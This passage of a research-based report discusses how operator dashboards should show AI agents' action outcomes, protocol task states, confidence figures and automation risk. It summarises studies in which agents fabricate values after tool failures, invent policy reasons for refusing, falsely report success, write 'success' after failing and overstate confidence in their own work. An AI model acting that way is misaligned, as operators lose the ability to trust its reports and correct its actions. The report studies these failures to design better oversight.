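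Suppose an agent requests a restart of three servers, and a later check finds that one did restart. If the check also shows that the other two did not, "partly done" is correct and the operator can restart those two. If the check cannot reach them, their status is unknown, and a second restart could interrupt servers that are already working. "Partly done" could describe either case, so the screen should list a status for each server.

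Agents also seem to need an outside check most when a tool partly succeeds. In a smaller test with 27 matched pairs, *Callability Is Not Operability* used tools that completed part of a job and overstated how much they had done. Verification improved the accuracy of the agents' final claims by 52 percentage points (95% interval 26 to 78), though this was a secondary result of the study.

### Task states in agent protocols

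Two protocols that connect agents to other software each define a fixed list of task states, which a designer might use as outcome labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for slow tool calls, in which a server can return a handle that the agent's software uses to check progress. An MCP task is therefore a single tool call, while an A2A task is a larger piece of work, closer to a run. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the states of A2A tasks.

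| Situation | MCP state | A2A state |
|---|---|---|
| Work has not finished | Working | Submitted or working |
| Work is waiting for someone | Input required | Input required or authentication required |
| Work ended without an error | Completed | Completed |
| The tool returned an error as its result | Completed, with an error flag in the result | No separate state |
| The exchange of messages broke down | Failed | No separate state |
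| The task ended with an error | Completed or failed, as above | Failed |
| Someone cancelled the work | Cancelled | Canceled |
| The agent declined | None | Rejected |
| A guardrail blocked an action | None | None |
| Nobody can tell what happened | None | Unspecified |

MCP's "completed" is the most dangerous entry for a screen designer. The specification reserves "failed" for errors in the protocol's own messages, so a tool call that returns an error counts as completed. If the traffic-shift tool had returned an error because of the change freeze, the task would be "completed", and a dashboard that colours tasks by state would show it in green. That definition suits the software waiting on the task, which only has to detect that an answer has arrived. To show the outcome, the screen must also read the error flag inside the result, and a result without that flag means only that the tool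 reported no error.

"Failed" can also mislead in MCP. A server may mark a task as failed once its time limit has passed, even though the change may have taken effect. The operator should see such a task labelled "unknown".

Like the valve light, a screen that displays "cancelled" as soon as the operator presses the button shows only that a command was sent. An MCP server must acknowledge a cancellation request but does not have to stop the work, and a task can still finish after the acknowledgement. The interface should display "cancellation requested" until the server reports a final state, then check for any changes made before the task stopped.

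A2A has more of the states an operator needs. "Authentication required" covers a task that needs a credential or a person's approval (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Entering that state does not authorise anything. "Unspecified" means the task's condition is unknown or indeterminate. In Protocol Buffers, the data format behind A2A, a reader also gets this value when the sender never filled in the field. A screen should therefore treat it as missing information, not as the result of an inconclusive investigation.

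The A2A state closest to "blocked" is "rejected", which means the agent "has decided to not perform the task". The definition covers cases where the agent has determined it can't proceed, so an agent could report "rejected" after a guardrail stops it. But then the operator couldn't tell a block from a refusal, and the two need different remedies.

"Blocked" would be a poor status for a whole A2A task, because an agent can have one action blocked, find a permitted alternative and complete the task. The operator may still want to know about the blocked attempt. MCP tasks are small enough for the label, but if a guardrail stops a call before it reaches the server, the server never creates a task to label. **"Blocked" should therefore be a status for individual actions, and the screen has to get it from the guardrail's own record.** Both protocols allow a message alongside the state that could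 mention a block, but a prose message has the same weaknesses as any other report.

### A reply marked "ok" with no usable data

A tool can also return a well-formed reply that contains nothing the agent can use. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what models tell people when this happens. Each question asked for an exact value, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, that the model could get only from one tool. The test software forced the model to call the tool, which returned the same unusable result on every call.

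Two of the eight types of failure came with the status "error". The other six came with the status "ok", even though the value was missing, unreadable or out of date. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer a leading model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted its answers into four groups:

- An honest report withholds the value and blames the tool's result.
- An unfaithful refusal withholds the value but gives a false reason, such as a policy.
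- A hedged answer gives a value with a warning.
- A fabrication gives a value without a warning.

The dishonest rate is the share of all answers that were fabrications or unfaithful refusals. It was 14.10% over 688 questions when the model had instructions like those in a working product, which told it to base its answer on the tool's result. The rate depended heavily on the tool's status.

| What the tool returned | Tool's status | Dishonest answers |
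|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| Value replaced by a "redacted" marker | OK | 45.3% |
| Unreadable value | OK | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Reply without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| Empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |

The often-quoted figure of 45.3% is the worst case, and the average for the six failures marked "ok" is about 19%. These rates also use a broad definition of fabrication that includes both an account balance of "#Zx!!", which few operators would believe, and invented sums of money that look real. An old reading presented as current is probably more dangerous than either, because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

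Sethi and colleagues then told the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before each answer. The rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.10% (97 answers) to 0.87% (6 answers). Two other instructions told the model to check the tool's result but didn't give it a failure label, and the rates with those were 4.5% and 6.5%.

The researchers conclude that models need a permitted alternative to answering. This is plausible because none of the nine agent frameworks they examined gave the model instructions for when a tool fails. But the successful instruction also named most of the benchmark's failures, including empty results and redacted values, which may have contributed to the gain. The instruction worked less well when added to the frameworks' own prompts. In subject areas held back for testing, it reduced the rate under CrewAI's prompt from 28.3%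 to 6.1%. Across all areas, it reduced LlamaIndex's rate from 13.4% to 3.6% and smolagents' from 12.1% to 5.8%.

A more direct remedy is to correct the status before the model sees it. Software around the tool can check whether the reply contains a current, readable value in the right field, and change "ok" to "error" if it doesn't. Sethi and colleagues expect this to reduce dishonest answers because models handled marked errors so well, but they have not tested it. The check also helps operators, because the label on their screen no longer depends on the model.

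### Invented policies

Some of the dishonest answers can make a failed action look "blocked". In an example from Sethi and colleagues, a tool returns an unreadable balance and the model replies that it is "not able to access account balances". The tool exists to provide account balances, so the reason is false. An operator who believed it would look for a permission problem while the account service stayed broken.

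This was rare in the main test. The published rates imply about 12 invented reasons in 688 answers with neutral instructions, and one with product-like instructions. Sethi and colleagues cite Aarushi Singh's earlier study, *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, which found that adding safety language to the instructions made such refusals more common. Organisations that deploy agents with long safety policies may therefore see more of them.

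Invented reasons for refusing are hard to count because some reasons that look invented are true. In another 336 questions, the tool did not offer the requested value, so a model that said so was right. The AI judge still labelled some of these refusals unfaithful, but a human checker agreed with none of the ten such labels in a sample. Sethi and colleagues left all 336 questions out of the main results.

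A screen can avoid the problem by showing "blocked" only when a guardrail decision exists for that action. If the agent mentions a policy but no such decision exists, the screen should take the status from the tool's result and display the agent's explanation separately. A model that declines because of its training may also describe this as a policy, and the screen should label that outcome "declined".

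### Failures in plain view

Clear error messages do not always prevent false reports, despite the zeros in the Sethi results. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, found many false reports even when the tool's failure was visible to the model. They wrote 100 tasks in which, for example, an attachment was missing or a test program crashed. Each model received the user's request and the failed result, and only had to write the reply.

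The study compared three reporting policies. The baseline was an instruction to give an accurate and helpful response. The transparency instruction added a ban on unsupported claims and a requirement to disclose the limitation. The evidence contract required fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. Six models answered every task twice under each policy, and people scored all 3,600 responses.

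| Outcome | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful response | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

More capable models did not do better at baseline. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of false success, at 34%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, had the lowest, at 6%. The transparency instruction reduced Claude Sonnet 5's rate to 3% but left Nemotron Super 3's at 20.5%. With the evidence contract, no model's rate was above 2%.

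The difference from the Sethi results probably comes from the users' requests. A fifth of the tasks demanded a choice between fixed answers, and another fifth asked the model to conceal the failure. The first three models tested, which also included GPT-5.6 Terra, falsely reported success in 85% of the forced-choice tasks. Those tasks account for 17 of the 28.5 percentage points in the three models' baseline rate. Neutral requests, urgent requests and requests that implied an expected answer produced almost no false successes. The tasks also differed between request types, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern suggests that a screen or form accepting only "yes" or "no" could cause false reports.

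The study does not show which part of the evidence contract helped, because the four fields came with other new instructions. Only one person scored each response, so the study could not measure agreement between scorers, and the four-field format could have shown the scorer which policy the model had followed. The tasks were artificial, mostly had one step, and included no cases of partial success.

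The study's largest gap for operators is that every tool failed, so a model that always reported failure would have had no false successes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the contract makes models report real successes as failures. Suppose tools fail in 10 of 100 runs. If the study's rates held, the contract would prevent about two false successes. But if it also made the model report 5% of the 90 real successes as failures, it would create four or five false failures, some of which might lead an operator to repeat a completed change. The Sethi benchmark has the same gap, since all of its tool results were unusable and "FAILED" was always the right answer.

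### Who may write the status

Both experiments improved what models wrote about failures. But a status line that the model fills in is still part of its report, and in the AppWorld runs in the previous section, agents wrote "success" in a fixed field after they had failed.

Sethi and colleagues propose using their status line as an automatic detector, because software can find it with a simple text search. Between 99.7% and 99.9% of the answers marked "FAILED" were honest. Since every tool had failed, this figure measures how often the text below a correct label was also true, not how well the label separates working tools from broken ones. A few answers gave a false explanation after the correct label.

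Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, propose a stricter division of work between the agent and the server. Before a tool call runs, the agent fills in a form that states, among other things, which tool it will use, what the call will affect and how risky it is. The server treats each entry as an unproven claim and checks it against facts it holds independently. If a fact is missing, the result is "unknown", whatever the agent claimed.

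For a numerical limit, the comparison is

b(call) ≤ b(claim) ≤ b(authorised)

Suppose the operator has authorised moving up to 30% of the traffic. The agent states that it will move no more than 20%, but its call would move 50%. The server denies the call because it exceeds both limits. If information is missing or uncertain, the server sends the action to a person. Even when everything matches, the action still has to pass the ordinary checks.

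Some entries can only make the server more cautious. If an agent reports high uncertainty, the action goes to a person, but a report of low uncertainty has no effect because the server cannot confirm it. Nor can an agent lower the server's risk rating by describing an action as safe. In 136 test scenarios, the system let through none of the 96 serious contradictions. The researchers wrote those scenarios to match their own rules, so the result shows that the software follows the rules, but not how the rules would perform in ordinary use or whether operators would understand them.

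Zhu and Wang designed this for actions that have not yet happened, but the same asymmetry suits outcomes. An agent's report of failure should be enough to prompt a check, but its report of success should leave the status unchanged. Advani's counts in the previous section support this, since admissions of failure were much stronger evidence than claims of success.

Each status has a component suited to record it. The logging software can record that a request was sent or accepted, the guardrail can record a block, and the approval system can record a wait. "Succeeded" and "failed" require a check that reads the system after the action. Only "proposed" and "declined" rely mainly on the agent's own statements, though the log can confirm that no call followed.

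The check should be independent of the agent that did the work. In TaskVM, a separate verifier compares new screenshots with the values the user wanted, and the agent cannot mark its own task complete. The interface shows desired and observed values side by side, so users can tell a new target from an actual change in the system. In an automated test, TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that worked directly from screenshots and 17 for one that planned first. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent.

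That is a small advantage for the extra time, and it comes from the whole system, not just the verifier. TaskVM's verifier uses GPT-5.6 Sol, the same language model that carries out the task. It has separate instructions and no access to the agent's reasoning, but it may misread a screenshot in the same way as the agent. Where the system has a start time or a database record to query, a program can make the comparison without that risk.

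For the payment incident, a screen that kept the recorded status apart from the agent's account would look like this:

| Attempted action | Status from system records | Basis for the status | Agent's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read response times | Succeeded | Usable readings returned | Not mentioned |
| Shift traffic | Blocked | Change-freeze decision | "Traffic has been rebalanced" |
| Restart slow servers | Unknown | No reply and no later reading | Not mentioned |

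The claim that "the service is stabilising" needs its own line because it does not belong to any of the three actions. Its status should be "unknown" until someone measures response times again.

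## What a confidence figure means and whether it helps

A status label can cover only what the software has observed. Operators also have to judge things that nobody has observed yet, such as whether the slow servers caused the payment problem and whether a restart would fix it. Confidence figures are widely recommended to help with these judgements, but an operator who sees "82%" beside the diagnosis agent's work first has to know what the figure refers to.

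### Four readings of "82%"

| Subject of the figure | Claim in the payment incident | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | One group of servers is slower than the others | A fresh reading of response times |
| A diagnosis | That group is the cause of the slow payments | A later investigation of the incident |
| One action | The restart will take effect | A server start time later than the request |
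| The whole run | Payments will be back to normal when the run ends | Response times measured at the end |

An agent could reasonably be 99% confident of a fact but only 40% confident that the run will succeed. An operator who mistakes the first figure for the second will greatly overestimate the run's chance of success.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that a confidence figure is better applied to the whole run than to a single step. Long tasks usually have several valid routes to the goal, so a single step has no clear right answer, while the run either reaches the goal or doesn't. A figure for the whole run suits an operator deciding whether to let it continue, but is less useful to someone answering an approval prompt, because a run can succeed despite one bad action.

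A confidence figure also applies only to the time it was given. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's confidence as the probability of success given the information available when someone asks. In the payment incident, the change freeze blocked the traffic shift, so an estimate made before the block was out of date after it. No confidence figure includes the harm that a wrong action would do.

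### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence figure is calibrated if claims that carry it turn out right at the stated rate. Write *c* for the stated confidence and *Y* for the result, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Calibration then means

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value *p* that appears. Of all the diagnoses marked "82%", 82% should be correct.

The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts *n* predictions into *M* bins by stated confidence, compares each bin's average confidence with its success rate, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

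ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose an agent rates 60 runs at 90% confidence and 40 runs at 60%. If 45 of the 60 succeed, that bin's success rate is 75%, 15 percentage points below the stated confidence. If 24 of the 40 succeed, the other bin has no gap. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the runs gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

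Discrimination is the ability to give correct claims higher confidence figures than incorrect ones. AUROC, which Advani used to test AI judges, can also measure this. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher figure, with ties counted as half.

A figure can have either property without the other. About 82% of the customer-service runs in Advani's study succeeded, so printing "82%" on every run would have given an ECE below 0.01. The AUROC would have been 0.5, the same as guessing, because successes and failures would all have shown the same number. If the screen had instead printed 60% on each success and 50% on each failure, an operator could have separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the ECE would have been about 0.42.

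Whether discrimination or calibration matters more depends on the decision. Someone with fifty finished runs and time to check five needs discrimination. Someone deciding whether one restart is likely enough to work also needs calibration, because that decision depends on the size of the number. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recommend looking at both and note that ECE is a rough measure. It changes with the number of bins and tends to be too high in small samples.

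Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. Given enough past results, a simple formula can correct every "90%" to "75%". But a formula that lowers all the figures while keeping their order does not change discrimination.

### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose a run needs twenty steps to succeed, and each has a 95% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

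0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A run of twenty steps, each labelled "95%", could fail almost two times in three. For the whole run to succeed 95% of the time, each step would need to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

Multiplying the confidence figures for each step is correct when the steps are independent, but an agent's steps rarely are, since each one builds on the last. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss in which two steps both succeed on heads and both fail on tails. A figure of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step, and multiplying gives 25% for the pair, but the pair succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the figures are still calibrated and still multiply to 25%, but the pair never succeeds.

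For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact expression is

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two results. With zero correlation, only the product remains.

**If each of twenty steps has a calibrated confidence figure of 95%, the run's success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.** It is 95% if all the steps fail together, in the same 5% of runs. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, the twenty separate shares of 5% add up to 100%, so every run has a failed step. The run's success rate can be calculated by multiplying each step's chance of success given that all the earlier steps have succeeded, but the individual labels don't provide those chances.

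Failures seem to cluster. An agent that misreads the first set of response times may get everything after it wrong. Lin and colleagues tested two models in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and found positive dependence in both, meaning that success at one step made success at later steps more likely. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the steps' success probabilities therefore underestimated the chance of completing them all. In chains of linked questions, they found the effect in only one of four conditions, and only barely in that one.

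The product is also too low for agents that can recover from a failed step by repeating a query or trying another route, because multiplying counts any run with a failed step as a failure.

Overconfident step figures have the opposite effect, making the combined figure too high. If steps marked "95%" succeed 90% of the time, the chance that twenty independent steps all succeed is 12%, not 36%. A screen should therefore not multiply step figures to estimate a run's chance of success. Lin and colleagues suggest that an organisation with enough finished runs whose outcomes are known may do better to estimate that chance directly from those runs.

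### Where the number comes from

There are four common ways to get a confidence figure. Using the model's token probabilities takes the least extra computation. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to each one as it writes. Software can show these probabilities word by word or average them over an answer. However, they measure the choice of wording, so probability is split between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" even though both mean the same thing.

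Sampling avoids this by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree in meaning. It is harder to apply to agents because repeating whole runs is expensive, and some actions, such as restarting live payment servers, can't be repeated just to see how often they help. Comparing proposed actions instead is also hard, since two different commands may have the same effect.

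The designer can also ask the model for a percentage. This works with any model, but research that Lin and colleagues review suggests that training on human preferences can make the answers more overconfident.

The remaining option is to build a separate estimator from past runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) criticises methods that judge a run only by its last action, and uses the token probabilities from every step. A simple model turns features of the whole run into a probability of success. Lin and colleagues report that the method's developers tested it on eight benchmarks.

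An agent's estimate of its own uncertainty leaves out much of what can go wrong. Tools return stale or faulty data and live systems change, and the model can't measure these risks by introspection. For example, a change agent that has no information about a change freeze may report high confidence that its traffic shift will go through.

Hathidara tried training the stated figure against the final outcome. At each step the agent gave a confidence *c* that the run would succeed, and training rewarded it with

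1 − (c − Y)²

This scoring rewards honesty. If the true chance is 70%, always stating 70% scores 0.79 on average, while always stating 100% scores 0.70. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, working in ALFWorld, in the TextWorld text games and in WebShop, a simulated shop.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC from step number and output length alone |
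|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The last column shows that in two of the three environments, a formula using only how far the run had got and how much the agent had written did better than the trained confidence figure. But these two factors don't explain all of the improvement from training. After Hathidara removed their influence, the trained agent's AUROC was still 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's fell to about chance.

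Those tests used recorded runs. When the agent trained on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. It could identify from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it still had difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An operator could use such a figure to decide which jobs to give the agent, but it would be a weaker guide to whether the current run has gone wrong.

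Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison with four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a prediction based on the step number. The agents were also overconfident late in runs, but averaging all the steps together hid this, so anyone checking calibration should look at early and late steps separately.

### What agents predict about their own work

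Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, to three leading models of late 2025. For each model, a second agent built on that model read the task and the finished patch, explored the code without being able to run the tests, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
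| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |

For an operator, the AUROC column shows a more serious problem than the gap between the second and third columns. Under this standard review, 72% of the estimates for failed patches were 70% or higher, so an operator who accepted every patch rated at or above 70% would have accepted most of the failed patches.

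Kaddour and colleagues corrected the overconfidence with a formula, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-5.2 Codex from 0.42 to 0.01. But with discrimination this weak, the corrected figures would probably be near 35% for almost every patch. They would be accurate on average but of little help in choosing which patches to check.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate worked somewhat better, and ECE fell for all three models. In one case, the ordinary reviewer was 85% confident in a plausible one-line change that failed. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later function would drop the new field, and was only 25% confident. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the new instructions lowered confidence in good and bad patches alike. With Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more for bad patches than for good ones, but with 100 tasks the difference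 was not statistically significant. Looking for bugs raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 a patch.

In predictions made before any work had started, the three models agreed on success or failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A screen that showed "3 of 3 models agree" would have made predictions that were usually wrong look more reliable.

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a line showing confidence as the agent worked would have fallen in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. It would have fallen by nearly the same amount whether the run was heading for success or failure, so the drop would have given operators little help in predicting the outcome. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite movement on another set of software tasks, where the Claude Sonnet models grew more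 overconfident as they worked. Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent itself after every tool call, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent assess its progress. That may account for the difference, though the models and tasks also differed.

Barkan and colleagues report slightly more encouraging results on discrimination. On 1,140 short programming tasks, every model overestimated its success, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. In another test, models could accept or decline paid contracts, gaining a dollar for a success and losing one for a failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the inflated estimates were the main thing that cost them money. Some models learned to accept fewer contracts after failing.

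All of these models now have newer versions. In the Claude family, overconfidence on the short tasks shrank steadily as the models became more capable, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. An organisation therefore can't assume that a newer agent is still overconfident or that the problem has been fixed, and has to measure the agent's overconfidence on its own work.

### Pilots, incomes and city photographs

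*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) is an early test, again from aviation, of whether a good confidence figure helps the person reading it. The study used a neural network-based aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated figure for its confidence.

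The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is the best result for confidence displays among the experiments here, but the conditions were favourable because the pilots were experts and could soon tell from the aircraft's behaviour whether a response had worked. The experiment compared the updated display with a fixed reliability figure, so it shows the value of a figure that changes with the situation, but not how pilots would have done without a figure.

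*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared people who saw a confidence figure with people who didn't. Its 72 online participants predicted whether a person in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, they gave their own answer, then chose between it and the AI's. The confidence figure showed how often the AI was correct on similar people, as "N times out of 10", and the researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

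Participants who saw the AI's confidence figure switched to its answer more often when the figure was above 80%, while those who didn't see it relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. Yet showing the figure did not improve final accuracy. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. When the figure was low, participants had reason to distrust the AI's answer but no better answer of their own. When it was very high, they mostly agreed with the AI already.

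The result counts against the usual argument that calibrated trust leads to better decisions. A low confidence figure helps an operator only if they have another way to check. The pilots could watch the aircraft, and the operator of the payment service can take another reading. Participants looking at a stranger's age and occupation had no such check. Even knowing the stranger's marital status, which some versions of the AI lacked, did not make the figure more useful to them.

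Both experiments used trustworthy confidence figures. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs, choosing among three answers before and after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI was right 70% of the time for all participants, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for a third of them, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest.

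| Average stated confidence | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | – | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41% | – | 7.2 points |

Shifting the AI's stated confidence by ten points either way removed roughly 40% of the benefit of its advice. Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study were overconfident by 34 to 55 points, well beyond any shift tested here.

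Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 more people, telling them during practice that the AI was overconfident or underconfident and whether each answer was right. About three quarters now recognised the fault. They followed the overconfident AI's bad advice less often, but they also trusted its answers less and rejected more of its good advice, so their results were no better overall. This suggests that warning people about a misleading confidence figure is not an adequate substitute for correcting it.

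### Percentages, bands, hedges and highlights

These experiments all used one number for the whole answer. An agent's report usually contains several claims, and a designer could mark the uncertainty of each one. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared showing uncertainty at three levels of detail with showing none. Their 192 participants, none of whom worked in medicine, answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model that was wrong on four of them. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding.

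One group saw a single bar showing the model's uncertainty for the whole response. A second saw the response broken into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. A third saw the response with the words with the highest uncertainty shaded red.

The shaded words were meant as a warning, but they made people agree with the model more often, in 73% of cases compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty. Word probabilities reflect uncertainty about phrasing as much as uncertainty about facts, and readers may assume that a mostly unshaded answer has been verified. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, and others called it "visual noise".

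The step-by-step percentages reduced checking but did not change agreement. Participants who saw them searched the web in 25% of cases, compared with 34% for the group without uncertainty, and clicked fewer links, although the paper's figures for links are inconsistent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check. A screen that attached a percentage to every step of a run might similarly lead operators to look at the agent's assessment of the log instead of the log itself. The single bar did not significantly change agreement or checking, but it made people less sure of their own answers.

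Each level of detail used a different estimation method and a different display, so the study cannot separate their effects. Its results still make it hard to believe that finer detail is automatically safer.

Words are the most natural way for an agent that already writes a report to express confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but…" reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but…" worked less well. But nobody can check whether "I'm not sure" is calibrated until someone decides what success rate it stands for, and a hedge inside the report has all the report's weaknesses. The screen can show the agent's hedges and still fill the confidence field from another source.

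A confidence percentage is at least easy to read. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 pedestrians in virtual reality with a driverless car that showed either a confidence percentage or a hesitant pattern of braking. They found the percentage clearer and preferred it. But the car always stopped and the percentages were invented, so the test could show whether people understood the display but not whether they relied on the car at the right times.

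A figure such as "82%" is too precise. If an organisation has 25 past diagnoses with about that figure, and 82% of them proved correct, the margin of error is about 15 points in either direction. The difference between 82% and 79% is then meaningless, but an operator may well act on it. A band such as "65–95%, from 25 similar diagnoses" represents the uncertainty more accurately, and its width shows the operator how much experience it is based on. There is little direct evidence for bands. Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which displays with ordered levels of uncertainty improved how people relied on a model. The "N times out of 10" wording in the income experiment was also, in effect, a coarse scale, and people used it well.

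### Is a wrong figure worse than none?

Critics of confidence displays argue that a wrong number is worse than none, because it gives the operator a false reason to act. The photograph experiment didn't test this, because everyone in it saw a figure. It shows only that a wrong figure is worse than a right one. People with the overconfident AI were still 7.2 points more accurate than they had been alone, but they might have gained more or less from the same advice without a number.

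The medical study did include a group with no figure, and the estimates it displayed were uncalibrated, as many in real products are. Accuracy was 66% without any uncertainty display, 62% with the single bar and 65% with each of the other two displays. None of the differences was statistically significant. So the objection has not been proved, but the study did not show that the displays helped either, and two of them changed people's behaviour in ways a designer would not want.

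The objection also conflates two ways a confidence figure can be wrong. A figure that is 20 points too high on every run still ranks the runs correctly, so an operator can safely use it to choose which five to inspect. It becomes dangerous when someone reads it as a probability, or when software approves everything above 70%. A figure that doesn't separate successes from failures is useless for choosing, even after perfect recalibration, and the estimates for finished patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study came close to that. It would have been better to show no figure for those patches, because it added only reassurance.

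Operators can't easily discover any of this themselves, as the people with the photographs showed. The organisation therefore has to test the figure on its own runs before displaying it, for each kind of claim and for early and late steps. For the payment service, that means collecting past incidents in which someone later established the cause, and comparing that cause with the diagnosis agent's answer and confidence figure. A new agent has no such history, so its confidence field should read "not yet tested".

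## Automation risk and how it differs from confidence

Automation risk is the harm an operator should expect if an action goes ahead without a person checking it. It is specific to one proposed action, with its particular arguments, at a particular time. Restarting an idle test server and restarting every payment server may use the same tool and have the same confidence figure, but a mistake in the second would do far more harm.

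### Five components

- Chance of error is the probability that the action is wrong. A calibrated confidence figure of 90% for the action puts this at 10%.
- Size of the consequence is how badly a mistake hurts each person or system it touches.
- Reach is how many people or systems it touches.
- Reversibility is whether anyone can restore the earlier state, and at what cost.
- Time left is how long someone has to notice the mistake before the harm becomes permanent.

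Confidence therefore supplies only the first component. A simple formula combines all five:

R = p × [d × U + (1 − d) × H]

Here *p* is the chance of error, and *H* is the full harm if nobody catches the mistake, which depends on size and reach. *U* is the loss involved in catching and undoing the mistake, and *d* is the chance that someone catches and undoes it in time. If nobody can undo the action, *U* is as large as *H*, and catching the mistake doesn't reduce the loss.

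Automation risk can change while the agent's confidence stays the same. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a traffic shift, so the shift has a 10% chance of being wrong. A wrong shift costs 500 if it is reversed within minutes and 20,000 if it is left until morning. If an operator is watching and has a 90% chance of catching the mistake, the risk, measured as expected cost, is 0.1 × (0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 20,000), or 245. If the same shift happens at night and the chance of catching the mistake is 50%, the risk is 1,025.

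*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the consequences of agents' actions, considering reversibility, reach and whether an action gives someone lasting access. The risk from lasting access is easy to miss because a new administrator account, for example, harms nobody until someone misuses it.

### Other things that people call risk

People often use the word "risk" much more loosely. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agent products. The developers raised risks that included inaccurate models (19 developers), attacks on connected systems (10) and results that nobody could reproduce (8). Economists also use "automation risk" for the chance that machines will take over a job, which is a separate subject.

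Three other quantities are easy to confuse with automation risk on an operator's screen.

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How likely a claim or action is to be right | The restart has a 90% chance of working |
| Danger of a tool | The harm the tool could do in any use | The restart tool can stop every payment server |
| Incident severity | The harm from the existing problem | Slow payments lose 1,000 a minute |
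| Automation risk | The expected harm from one unchecked action | Restarting an idle test server would cost almost nothing |

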